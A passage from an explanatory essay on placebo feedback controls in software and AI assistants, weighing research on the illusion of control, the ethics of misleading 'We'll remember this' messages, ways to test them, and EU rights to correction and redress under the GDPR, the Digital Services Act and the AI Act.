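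Other research also suggests caution about strong claims for placebo controls. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted. But Honeycutt and colleagues cite a study of a tool that recommends academic papers, in which people who could adjust its settings judged the same recommendations to be more relevant. A control with no effect can probably improve people's opinion of a system, but usually not by much.

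### Trust that a control hasn't earned

Even a small placebo effect creates an ethical problem, because the company gains trust without improving the product. If the assistant tells Ines "We'll remember this" but only records her click, she may stop checking her claims. Most of her tickets were already filed correctly, so she could take months to notice that nothing had changed. If she then blames herself for choosing the wrong setting, as some of Vaccaro and colleagues' participants did, the company won't receive a complaint.

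Controls can also encourage people to take risks. Hsu and colleagues cite research in which people with finer control over how their information was shared chose to share more of it. They also describe a Facebook setting that appeared to restrict information to friends, although Facebook still shared it with outside apps those friends used. The case led to a $5 billion settlement. A person who relied on that setting could have been worse off than someone who had no setting and therefore posted less.

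Some people defend harmless deception in design, such as the buttons sometimes found at pedestrian crossings and in lifts that do nothing except give people a sense of control. Hsu and colleagues think placebo controls on social media are rarely ethical, but they suggest possible exceptions. For example, a platform might ignore a request for more dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder, on the grounds that the person would endorse this to protect their health. The platform could instead refuse openly and explain why. That would protect the person without guessing which deceptions they would accept, and they could object if the platform had misjudged them.

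Many real controls only partly work. In Mozilla's audit, YouTube's "Not interested" button prevented about a tenth of bad recommendations. That makes it more than a placebo, but a message such as "We won't recommend this again" would mislead users if similar videos kept appearing.

A company can't judge from user satisfaction whether its message is true. The expenses company could test its message by applying corrections for a randomly chosen half of its users for a month, promising nothing to either half, and counting how often the same mistake recurs in each. If 10% of later train tickets are misfiled without the corrections and 9% with them, "We'll file these correctly from now on" would be an exaggeration, but it would be close to the truth if the corrections cut the rate to 0.1%.

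A misleading control may also be illegal. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that could affect their choices. Hsu and colleagues argue that their findings strengthen the case for regulators to monitor what users expect a control to do. However, the small effect they measured suggests that some placebo controls change people's opinions very little.

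### When EU law requires more than a feedback button

A company can usually decide what to do with a thumbs-down, but people in the EU have stronger rights when an error concerns their personal data, a significant automated decision or the moderation of online content.

**Correcting personal data.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected (Article 16). The category on Ines's claim is information about her, so if the feedback button didn't work, she could ask her employer to correct it. Her employer would normally have to tell her what it had done within one month, or within three months for complex requests. If it refused, it would have to explain why and tell her that she could complain to the data protection authority or go to court. It would also have to send the correction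 to anyone who had received the wrong record, such as an outside payroll company, unless this was impossible or took disproportionate effort.

These duties resemble confirming, repairing and reporting back, but they concern existing records. Article 16 doesn't require the assistant's supplier to retrain the classifier, so the classifier could still file the next ticket under meals.

**Contesting an automated decision.** Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions a system makes without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. A wrong expense category would rarely qualify, but automatically dismissing Ines for suspected fraud almost certainly would. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to human intervention,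 to give their side and to contest the decision. If a law authorises it, that law must include suitable safeguards.

Under the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a hosting service must confirm receipt when someone reports illegal content and gives contact details. It must then tell them its decision, whether it used automation to reach it, and how to challenge it. Online platforms, except small ones, must let people complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and can't leave the handling of these complaints entirely to software. People can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the company.

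These rules address much of what Zhang and colleagues' interviewees wanted, although the interviews took place before the rules applied and mostly with people outside the EU. Not every use of a feedback button counts as a formal complaint under the rules. For example, marking a lawful video "Not interested" doesn't entitle the user to a decision with reasons.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies owe their duties mainly to regulators. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. That data could include users' corrections, but the article doesn't entitle the person who made a correction to a reply. Article 86 separately lets people ask for an explanation of certain significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output.

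In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement includes the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so Article 72 has little practical effect as of late 2026. Once the rules apply, Article 72 will probably cover an assistant that an employer uses to evaluate its staff's performance or behaviour, but probably not one that only sorts receipts.
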